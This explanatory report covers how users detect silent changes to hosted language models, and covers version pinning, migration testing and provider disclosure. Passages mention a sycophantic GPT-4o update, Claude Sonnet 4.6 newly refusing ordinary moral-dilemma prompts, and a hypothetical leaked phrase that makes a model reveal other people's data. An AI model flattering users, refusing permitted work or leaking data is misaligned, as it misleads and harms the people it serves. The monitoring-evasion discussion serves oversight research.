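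Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this criticism soon after the study appeared. They also objected that the original test of prime numbers contained only primes. A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" gets none, though neither can tell primes from composites. A change in the model's usual guess would therefore look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

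Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, and the table shows the results for this larger set. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it did little better than guessing. The March version was better at this task, mainly because it followed the instruction to reason step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters, compared with four for the June version. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The study does not show whether a different prompt would have made the June version reason step by step and recover the lost accuracy.

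A test score alone therefore doesn't distinguish changed behaviour from lost ability, and either can harm a deployer. Software that ran GPT-4's code unedited would have failed in June even though the code had probably improved. By contrast, the search program in the last row of the table rejected some correct answers in March because GPT-4 did not follow the fixed format it required.

The researchers also measured how much the models' answers varied by chance. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed in March and 7.0% in June, so chance explains only a small part of the change. Such large shifts may not be typical. Chen and colleagues set out to show that big changes can occur on simple tasks, and they note that ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, mostly found shifts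 below 5% on common tests.

### Comparing samples of answers

Repeating a full set of tests is an expensive way to watch for changes. DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because the project cost $5 a day. Users who only want to know whether a model has changed also don't need to mark its answers. They only need to know whether the answers come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities.

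Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a method for detecting such changes in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). The user sends a set of prompts several times and stores the answers, then repeats this later. A program compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions where the two texts match. If the model is unchanged, an old answer should resemble a new one about as closely as it resembles another old one.

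Suppose two old answers match at 60% of positions on average, two new ones also match at 60%, and an old and a new one match at only 45%. The method adds the average match within the old batch to that within the new batch, then subtracts twice the average between batches, which gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.3. For an unchanged model, the result should be close to zero. This measure is the square of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy.

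The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with almost any service. It can also compare two companies that claim to host the same model. But small changes to the weights rarely alter the text enough to notice unless the user collects a great many answers.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some APIs return the answer along with the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates for each token, or fragment of text, usually as logarithms. Users can detect a change in these probabilities long before they could see it in the text. If a token's probability falls from 80% to 78%, the model will still choose it most of the time, so the change is hard to notice from the text alone.

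Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply. The prompt can be unrelated to the change because most changes, such as fine-tuning, affect nearly all of a model's weights and so slightly shift its response to every prompt.

The probabilities also fluctuate when the model has not changed. The provider processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects how the numbers are rounded. Different machines can also give slightly different results. The researchers therefore repeat the request, for example ten times at the start and ten times later, and average each token's log probability within each batch. They measure change as the average gap between the two sets of figures.

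To see whether chance could produce a gap that large, they pool the 20 responses and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten. If only one random split in a hundred produces a gap as large as the real one, the result has a p-value of 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small downloadable models. They fine-tuned the models, removed some of their weights or added random noise. They measured accuracy as the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

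| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of answers | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The advantage in cost is much clearer than the advantage in accuracy, because the confidence intervals for the first and third methods overlap. The researchers were also comparing their own method with other methods, though they published their code. The new method did much better on very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while comparing samples of answers worked reliably only when half the weights had been removed.

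The smallest change detected was a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusted the model's weights once in response to one conversation. Fine-tuning through an adapter was harder to detect. In one model, a single step with an adapter moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

The team then checked 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services, or about 0.86 per service per year. All but three of these changes were in models whose weights anyone can download, which users may expect to be the most stable.

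These changes are unconfirmed because nobody outside the companies knew what had happened. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In at least one case, on a service called Chutes, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the way tokens were displayed seemed to have changed.

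The team found no changes on the 19 OpenAI services it watched, but that doesn't establish that there were none. It observed the services for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, finding no changes in that time is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 detectable changes per service per year.

The main limitation is that few services provide the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned them. A provider can also make such checks more expensive by requiring longer answers. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens per answer from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The researchers give no reason for the new minimum.

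### Border inputs

The same four researchers and two others then looked for a method that is nearly as sensitive but needs only the text the model returns. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The model gives each token a score, divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. When only two tokens have a realistic chance, the leading one has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature. This gives:

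| Gap between the scores | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2.1 | 89.1% | over 99.9% |

Suppose two tokens are tied and an update moves the gap between their logits by 0.1. The leading token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5% at temperature 1, but to 73% at temperature 0.1. A user who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 3,100 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the first shift, but only about 35 for the second.

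Lowering the temperature makes detection harder if one token was already two points ahead, because the model then gives the same answer practically every time, both before and after the update. In the two-token case, the information each answer carries about a small shift is p(1 − p)/T², where p is the leading token's probability. For a tie, this rises a hundredfold, from 0.25 at temperature 1 to 25 at temperature 0.1. With a gap of two points, it falls to about 0.0000002 at temperature 0.1, because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T². Chauvin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes ever easier to detect if the leading tokens are tied, but small changes become ever harder to detect if one token is ahead.

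Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but computers round the scores, which makes ties more likely, and small fluctuations between requests can then change the answer. To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Every later check needs only three answers per prompt.

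Suppose the model splits its answers evenly between two tokens on each of the five prompts. If it hasn't changed, it has a 25% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row on any one prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five. A model that suddenly gives the same answer all three times on every prompt has therefore very probably changed.

In laboratory tests on nine small models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Comparing samples of answers, which the researchers adapted to low temperature for a fair test, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Border inputs reached 0.87 on models that had been fine-tuned for a single step.

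The team searched 131 commercial services and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. It had also monitored an earlier group of 53 services once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI confirmed one of these in its public change log, which said that on 29 January it had started sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. At least one of the eight changes was therefore not a silent update. The method can detect a change, but users have to check the provider's notices to find out whether it was disclosed.

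Border inputs don't work on every service. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, hides the reasoning that OpenAI's gpt-oss models write before they answer, so the researchers could not see the first token.

### Drift under an unchanged name

These methods react to any change, however trivial. Other researchers have looked for changes in behaviour that users would care about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. But the name was an alias, so OpenAI could point it to a new version.

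A change under a fixed name is more surprising. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models. A supplement examined whether one of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had changed between June and August 2026. Huang used a dated name for only one of the ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is also a fixed snapshot, and no dated version of it exists.

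The clearest change was in how often the model reasoned before answering. At the low effort setting, it reasoned in 59% of trials in June and in none in August. At the maximum setting, it still reasoned but wrote about 80% as much as before. A deployer who tested the low setting in June would, by August, have been relying on reasoning that no longer took place.

The model also began refusing to rate two dilemmas about a vet. It refused at least 471 of 480 requests with reasoning switched off or at low effort, but none of 480 during the same period with a fixed reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. Someone who tested only with the fixed budget would have missed the new refusals.

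With reasoning off, the effect of the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no" roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the effect of asking whether the model approved or opposed an action was −0.273 in both months, so a user who tracked only that effect would have missed the change.

Huang used the same command-line program for the June and August comparison and checked that the text it added to each request had not changed, apart from the date and the program's version number. Such programs can add so much text that an update to the program could look like an update to the model. Anthropic's program, for example, adds a system prompt of 17,766 characters to each request by default. Huang recommends calling the API directly and recording all the settings.

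Huang also repeated identical prompts on three other models to see how much answers vary without any known change. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after three to 14 days. So the same amount of disagreement could be a warning sign in one model and normal in another.

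The evidence comes from only one researcher and one model, and Huang did not run the repeat test on Sonnet 4.6 itself. The estimate that the order effect halved rests on 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons gave similar results. The model could also see the date in each request, though a later date alone seems unlikely to stop it from reasoning. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a fall from 59% to zero or for hundreds of new refusals.

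Huang found no notice of these changes and could not identify their cause. Anthropic warns only that changes to the serving layer can cause "minor differences" even when a model's name stays the same. If such a change was responsible, Anthropic kept its promise not to alter the weights, but users who relied on the low setting saw more than minor differences.

### Faults the provider did not intend

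A provider may not know that its own model has changed. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had made Claude's answers worse, including routing errors that sent requests to wrongly configured servers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin et al., 2026).

Intermittent faults like these are hard to detect from outside. If the affected requests were spread evenly, a user who repeated a bad request would have got a normal answer about five times out of six and might have blamed chance. The border-input method, as the researchers used it on live services, would probably have missed the fault. It flagged only shifts of at least 0.5 in the mix of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fault that affects 16% of requests can shift the mix by no more than 0.16 on average. A user could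 lower the threshold but would then need many more answers to avoid false alarms.

xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on employees who had acted without permission and one on a bad update. In cases like these, an outside monitor could alert the provider as well as its customers. Providers could also run the same checks on their own services, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper.

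### What detection cannot show

A detected change may not matter. Token probabilities and the outputs for border inputs can change after a single step of fine-tuning or a switch to a new type of computer chip, and neither necessarily affects any insurance claims. But three added quotation marks in a model's output can stop a product from working. Only tests on the user's own tasks can show whether a change matters. Chauvin and colleagues therefore see their method as a cheap alarm that prompts a closer investigation. An insurer might check token probabilities every hour and, after an alarm, rerun a few hundred stored claims, much as it would before moving to a new model.

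The threshold for an alarm also has to be strict, because hourly checks add up to 8,760 tests a year, and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each would produce about 438 of them. On live services, the 2025 study reported a change only if the measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This avoids most false alarms, but because the study compared each day with the one before, it could have missed a change introduced gradually over several weeks.

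Detecting a change seldom reveals its cause. New weights, a different system prompt, a compressed model and a faulty server can all shift the same output probabilities. Users may need to know the cause, because a fault will probably be corrected within days while a new model is likely to stay, but usually only the provider can tell them.

No outside test can prove that a model is unchanged. If the insurer reruns 300 stored claims and gets the same results, up to about 1% of similar claims could still turn out differently, again by the rule of three. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier studies of drift because none reports the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a finding of "no change" means that the model was stable or that the test was too weak to detect a change.

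Some changes affect only certain requests. OpenAI's router sent emotional conversations with GPT-4o to another model, and a monitor that sends the letter "x" would never have triggered it. It would also miss a filter that refuses questions about vets. A provider could also shorten a model's answers without changing the first token, or recognise the monitor's requests and answer them with the old model, although getting caught would badly damage its reputation.

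Most of these methods also require an API. People who use a chat application generally can't set the temperature or see the probabilities, so they can only compare answers by hand, as Replika's users did. Developers with API access may have contracts that discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could deter outside evaluation.

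Cryptography can provide stronger evidence, a mathematical proof that a given answer came from a given model. The zkLLM system can produce such proofs, but each takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a commercial service. A faster alternative, TOPLOC, checks a compact record of the model's internal calculations. Only the provider can create that record, so the method depends on the provider's cooperation.

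## What does version pinning guarantee, and how should a user change versions?

Monitoring reveals a change only after it has happened. Version pinning lets a deployer test a new snapshot first and decide when to move to it. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI tells developers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots, and recommends pinning a version and running tests on their own applications to keep it consistent. But much of the system can still change while a version is pinned, and the pin eventually expires.

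### What a pin fixes

When a developer requests a snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the provider undertakes to answer with one fixed set of weights. Most other parts of the system can still change:

| Part of the system | Does a pin fix it? | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the provider keeps its word | Record the snapshot's full name |
| The deployer's own prompt and settings | No, but the deployer controls them | Store the prompt and set every option explicitly |
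| The provider's filters and added instructions | No | Test which requests the model refuses |
| Numerical precision | Only if the host commits to one | Prefer a host that states it |
| Routing and hardware | No | Monitor the answers |
| Retirement date | No | Plan the next move well before it |

If a deployer leaves a setting blank, the provider's default applies, and the provider may change it. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 692 open-source projects and found that 304 (44%) called a model without setting the temperature. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers less random, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that it does not keep the same snapshot in service.

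The checker also found unpinned model names in 381 of the projects (55%). In a hand-checked sample, 87% of its pinning warnings were correct. The unpinned calls were in only about 3% of all files, so the fix is usually small. A project can send every request through shared code that rejects aliases.

A provider can also change how it serves a pinned model. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI replaced its paid priority service with a new "Fast mode" and automatically moved requests tagged "priority" to it. Pinning the model name could not have kept anyone on the old service, though the answers may well have stayed the same.

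Pinning doesn't extend a model's life. OpenAI plans to shut down the alias "gpt-5.1" and the snapshot "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" on the same day, 1 April 2027. The first GPT-4o snapshot lasts 29 months from the date in its name to its announced shutdown, o3 almost 20 and GPT-5 only 16. At that pace, a deployer would have to change models four to seven times in ten years, and more often if it adopted each snapshot late. A customer's fine-tuned version stops working when its base model is shut down.

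OpenAI recommends replacing the GPT-5 snapshot with "gpt-5.6-sol", a name without a date. Deployers should check whether this name is an alias before copying it into their code.

### Pinning in chat applications

People who use a chat application choose a product name rather than a dated snapshot, so an update like OpenAI's to GPT-5.5 Instant reaches them under the old name. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven providers that offer both a chat application and an API, and none disclosed which snapshot its chat application was running. Only Mistral listed updates to its chat application in its notes for developers.

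A user could switch to the API but would lose the application's features and might not find the same model there, as happened with GPT-4o.

Developers have more control. All nine providers in the study offered version names through their APIs, but only five documented how to pin a snapshot, and only two listed which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. One person scored the providers and a co-author checked the evidence, so another team might score a few differently.

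### The same model on different hosts

A user can't tell from a snapshot's name how a host runs the model, including whether the host adds extra filters, as Microsoft's Azure does, or what precision it uses, which Groq doesn't disclose. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Together AI stated the precision of each model. They conclude that the other six could do so too but choose not to.

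Groq also forwards requests for some older versions of Meta's Llama to newer ones. A deployer that had specified one of those older versions would get a different model without changing its code.

Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, withdrew the March 2024 version of its Command R model from its own API on 15 September 2025, while Amazon's Bedrock service kept it until 19 August 2026. Customers willing to move to Bedrock could use the model for another 11 months. A deployer that changes hosts should test the model as if it were a new version, because filters, precision and default settings may differ. It should also record which host it used, since "Command R, March 2024" could refer to either service and the two may behave differently.

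### What a content hash proves

Replicate, another host, identifies each version by a content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. A common kind has 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a well-designed hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash.

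DeepSeek could point "deepseek-v4-flash" at three successive models because nothing ties that name to particular files. But a content hash can belong to only one set of files, so a host that changed them would have to issue a new hash or falsely claim that the old one still applied. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes, so a deployer can record the hash during testing and request the same version later.

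An evaluator who sees only the API can check that Replicate reports the same hash, but can't see which files produced an answer. For that evaluator, Abraham and Bucknall's claim that the hash can be used to verify that the files now in service are identical, bit for bit, to the ones tested is too strong. If the files are public, the evaluator can download them, calculate their hash and confirm that it matches. That doesn't prove the server ran those files, but the evaluator could gather evidence by running the downloaded model and comparing its answers with the host's.

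A hash covers only the data used to compute it. If a package downloads its weights from elsewhere when it starts, the package's hash doesn't cover them, and it never covers a filter that the host puts in front of the model. For an outsider, then, a content hash is a precise promise from the host, which would be embarrassed to break it. It protects well against mix-ups and unannounced replacements by an honest host, but poorly against a dishonest one.

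Deployers can fully prove that their own files haven't changed by comparing hashes, because they hold both copies. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing AI in financial institutions, recommends keeping a register of approved system prompts and their hashes. Before each request, a program compares the hash of the prompt in use with the registered one. If they differ, it raises an alert and suspends the system. If they match, a bank knows that nobody has edited its instructions to the model and can rule out that cause when the answers change.

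### Setting the rules before testing

Because every pin expires, deployers need a routine for changing versions. Chishti and colleagues propose one with three parts. A "production contract" lists what the application requires of the model, with measurable limits. A set of tests, grouped by type of risk, checks each requirement separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the results with the limits and holds the new version for review if it misses any.

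Their example is a coding assistant. Its database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, including some mandatory ones. Structured data must follow the required format every time, and the security checks must find no violations. A new model that writes better database code but sometimes breaks the format would fail, even if its average score had risen.

If a new version fails its tests, the deployer can adapt its prompt, change the surrounding process or switch to a fallback, and then test again. Testing can keep a new version out only if the old one is still available. A deployer that uses an alias may already be running the new model when the tests begin, so its tests can detect a failure but can't keep the new model out.

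The researchers tried the approach by hand on seven of Anthropic's models. They wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data checking and structured output, and ran each three to five times. Code for databases and authentication stayed stable across models, while structured output varied more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in data the prompt had not requested. Separate tests for each risk revealed problems that one overall score could have hidden.

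One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. This is weak evidence of a silent change to the service, though Chishti and colleagues think it suggests one. They used Anthropic's web application, which didn't let them fix the version or the randomness of the answers. They report that answers to identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. They also admit that they chose their limits by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

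If a new model gets a certain case wrong one time in ten, a deployer who runs that case five times will miss the fault 59% of the time (0.9^5). The deployer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Few deployers can run every case that many times, but they can do so for the cases where an error would be most serious.

### Counting losses by severity

Suppose the insurer has to replace its pinned model and has kept 1,000 past claims whose correct outcome it knows. Before looking at any results, it sorts them by how much harm a wrong answer would do and decides how many negative flips, cases that go from right to wrong, it will accept in each group. It then runs both versions on all the claims:

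| Harm from a wrong answer | Claims | Wrong before, right now | Right before, wrong now | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 600 | 28 | 11 | 12 |
| Moderate | 300 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Serious | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 16 | |

The new model gets 24 more claims right (2.4 percentage points), but it fails because of one serious loss. Staff should rerun that claim and similar ones on the new model many times. If the fault is real and limited to one kind of claim, the insurer could adopt the new model and send those claims to a person. Setting the limit on serious losses beforehand matters because someone who has seen the gain of 24 claims will be tempted to excuse the single loss.

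Abbas and colleagues give a similar role to "failure budgets", the highest probability allowed for each kind of severe failure in a deployment. Lower cost or greater usefulness cannot make up for exceeding a budget. They add that a budget should hold for each affected group, not only on average. A model could meet the insurer's limits overall while making most of its new errors on claims written by people with limited English.

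The deployer should build the test set from real use, where its own odd cases appear, and store the set on its own systems. OpenAI offered a platform for storing and running such tests, but in June 2026 it announced that it would shut the platform down on 30 November. It set the same date for ending a service that stored customers' reusable prompts. If staff rewrite the prompt to suit the new model, they should use one part of the test set for that work and judge the result on the rest. Otherwise the prompt may work well only on the claims used to write it.

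### Moving in stages

A stored test set is not enough evidence on its own. Even if the new version had lost none of the 100 serious claims, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its loss rate at about 3%. The insurer can collect more evidence by running both versions on live claims, acting only on the old version's answers and having staff check where the two differ. At 20 claims a day, six months would cover about 3,600 claims. If one in ten is serious, as in the test set, about 360 would be serious, and finding no losses among them would lower the bound to about 0.8%. Staff would also have to check some of the answers on which the versions agree, to catch errors that both share.

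The deployer can then give the new version a small share of the real work and increase it step by step. For a small deployer, the early steps limit the damage but provide little evidence about the new version's error rate. A tenth of the insurer's claims is two a day, or 60 in a month, and handling 60 claims without an error would only show that the error rate is probably below 5%. An online shop with 100,000 requests a day would learn far more from the same share.

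The deployer also needs to be able to return to the old version. OpenAI could undo the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version, and a deployer can do the same only while its old snapshot is available. It should therefore finish migrating early enough to spend some weeks using the new version for real work before the old one shuts down. It should also keep staff who can do the most important work by hand.

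Narayanan and Nagaraj would be stricter with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as payments on their own. When a provider changes the underlying model, the institution would suspend the agent at once, discard its old record of normal behaviour, and repeat the full validation before letting the agent resume. They allow no exceptions for the two riskier of their three classes. Their approach is safe but hard on a bank that uses an alias, because the bank's work would stop whenever the provider released a new model. A bank with a pinned model could validate the replacement while the old agent kept running. Their evidence comes from a simulation of 17 invented agents with no real language model, so it doesn't show how the rules would work in a bank.

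### A simple measure of drift

Marking a thousand answers takes time. Abbas and colleagues suggest a quicker first measure, the share of requests for which the old and new versions reach a different outcome:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome the system reaches, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. For the insurer's 1,000 claims, the comparison might look like this:

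| | New: pay | New: reject | New: refer to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: pay | 560 | 10 | 20 | 590 |
| Old: reject | 15 | 190 | 15 | 220 |
| Old: refer to a person | 25 | 5 | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 600 | 205 | 195 | 1,000 |

The totals have barely changed, with 600 payments instead of 590, so a manager who watched only monthly figures would notice little. But 90 claims have a different outcome, so D is 9%. The first claims to read are the 25 that the old model referred to a person and the new model would pay.

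The measure doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so staff still have to read the 90 claims. Some of the differences will be due to chance, and the insurer can estimate how many by running the old version twice and comparing the results. If the old version differs from itself on 4% of claims, a 9% difference between versions is less alarming.

D's main limitation is that it misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. If both versions reject a claim but the new one cites a clause that isn't in the policy, D registers no change. It would also register none if a medical assistant still answered a question but now recommended the wrong dose. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair D with a check of whether the answers are correct. D can show which decisions have changed, but a low D is no evidence that a model is safe to adopt.

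### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face the same conflict between keeping a tested version and improving it. In the United States, a manufacturer may need a new authorisation for each significant change to a device. This suits a pacemaker better than software that is retrained every year, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer may make the changes in it without a separate authorisation for each one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

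The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans on 4 December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. A plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The guidance also covers labelling and quality control and sets out when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

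For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it once a year on images from more types of scanner. In the plan, the maker would name the test images, set a limit on how many strokes the new version may miss, and consider whether improving results on new scanners could worsen them on old ones. If a retrained version met the limits, the maker could release it under the plan. To make the program look for tumours as well, the maker would probably have to apply again.

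Much of this would work for a general model that a third party hosts. The insurer could write down in advance which changes it will consider, such as a newer snapshot or a revised prompt, and which tests each must pass. It could also list changes that need a new decision by its directors, such as letting the model pay claims without review. The insurer can test for its own narrow purpose, even though the provider of a general model has no single purpose against which to test every update.

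Describing the modifications is the difficult part. A device maker that trains its own model can say what it will change next year, whereas a deployer usually learns about a new model when the provider announces it. A deployer using a pinned snapshot can at least treat the whole replacement as one change and test it before use, but a deployer using an alias would be promising to control changes that the provider controls. A provider could help by publishing its own plan, stating what kinds of change it may make to a snapshot's filters or precision and what tests it will run first.

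The FDA also reviews the plan before the manufacturer relies on it. An insurer that sets its own limits has a reason to make them easy to meet, and in many fields no authority would check them. An auditor or an existing regulator could, but would need to understand the deployer's work as well as the model.

### Does pinning preserve faults?

The main objection to pinning is that it keeps a model's known faults and security holes. Suppose someone publishes a phrase that makes a customer-service model reveal other people's data. An update might fix this within a day for everyone on the alias, but customers who pinned the old version would stay exposed, perhaps for a year if their staff put off a migration that takes weeks of testing. Similarly, anyone who had pinned a sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have kept getting sycophantic responses.

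Pinning can also protect users from new faults, as it did in April 2025 for developers using dated GPT-4o snapshots. But this doesn't answer the objection, because deployers rarely know in advance whether the next update will be better or worse.

A stronger reply is that providers can separate urgent fixes from general improvements. Operating system makers do this by offering long-term versions that receive security fixes but few new features. A model provider could block the dangerous phrase with a filter, announce the date and the reason, and leave the pinned weights unchanged. The deployer could then rerun its most serious cases within hours instead of repeating a months-long migration. If the filter also blocked legitimate requests, the deployer would know the likely cause.

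The reply works less well when the fault is in the weights. A software company can often repair a few lines of code and leave the rest, but retraining may change answers that have nothing to do with the fault. A filter can't easily catch a tendency to flatter, for example, and OpenAI had to replace the weights to remove it. The provider should then issue the corrected model as a new snapshot, publish what it tested, and keep the old snapshot available long enough for deployers to compare the two.

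How long that should be depends on who bears the risk. If a pinned model sometimes misreads a date, mainly the deployer's own work suffers, so the deployer can reasonably live with the fault until it finishes its tests. If the model can be tricked into giving away strangers' data or helping with an attack, people who never agreed to the risk may be harmed. The provider then has good grounds to override the pin at once, provided it tells the deployer what it has done.

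## What should a provider disclose when it changes a model?

When a provider changes a model, deployers need to know which version changed, when, and with what measured effect, so they can decide what to test again. Providers publish a lot about their models but seldom all of this. The law requires them to disclose only some of it, mostly to regulators and business customers.

### What providers disclose now

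The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) measures what outsiders can learn about changes made to a model after its release. It covers nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

One person scored providers on 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between the chat application and the API, retirement, safety evaluations, repeatable answers and outside monitoring. Yes-or-no questions are worth one point, and questions with numerical answers, such as the length of notice before a retirement, are worth up to three. The scorer used public documents, contracts and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence for the co-author to check.

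The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere came second with 22. However, two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so its share of the available points (62.9%) was slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.2%). The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
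| A public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Change-log entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A change log that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to check that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |
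| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

Most providers test their models for safety and publish figures, but outsiders have no way to tell whether those figures apply to the model that answers their requests.

A low score means that Abraham and Bucknall found little public evidence of the practices they scored, which does not establish misconduct. Meta, for example, restricted access to its API during parts of the study, so they could not check some of its practices directly. The totals also combine different kinds of practice. Offering a setting that makes answers more repeatable counts as much as telling developers about changes, so a provider could raise its score without disclosing any change in a model's behaviour.

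Four extra questions for hosts cover the version served, fixed identifiers, historical records, and technical details such as precision. The hosts' scores barely differ, with six of the seven scoring three out of four and Fireworks AI scoring two.

### The chain of custody

An AI model's chain of custody is a checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the exact system that the provider now serves. Abraham and Bucknall count the chain as complete only if the evaluation names a unique version, that version is still available through the API, and the method is described in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. They found no complete chain at any of the nine providers.

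GPT-5 is the main example, because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. The system card is 40 pages long and gives safety scores by category for several variants. An auditor cannot tell from the card whether those scores apply to the model in the API, because OpenAI does not say which snapshot earned them. In the card, OpenAI calls the models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for changing families of models, whereas the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

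Naming the snapshot would solve only the first part of the problem. When the API returns a model name with its answer, the auditor must trust OpenAI that the name is right, and can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters match the ones OpenAI tested. Because OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, the auditor also can't tell which rules governed the tested system or whether they still apply.

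Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's name permanently refers to that snapshot. But some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, though customers can't treat those scores as measurements of the product they use. They also can't confirm that they are getting the tested snapshot.

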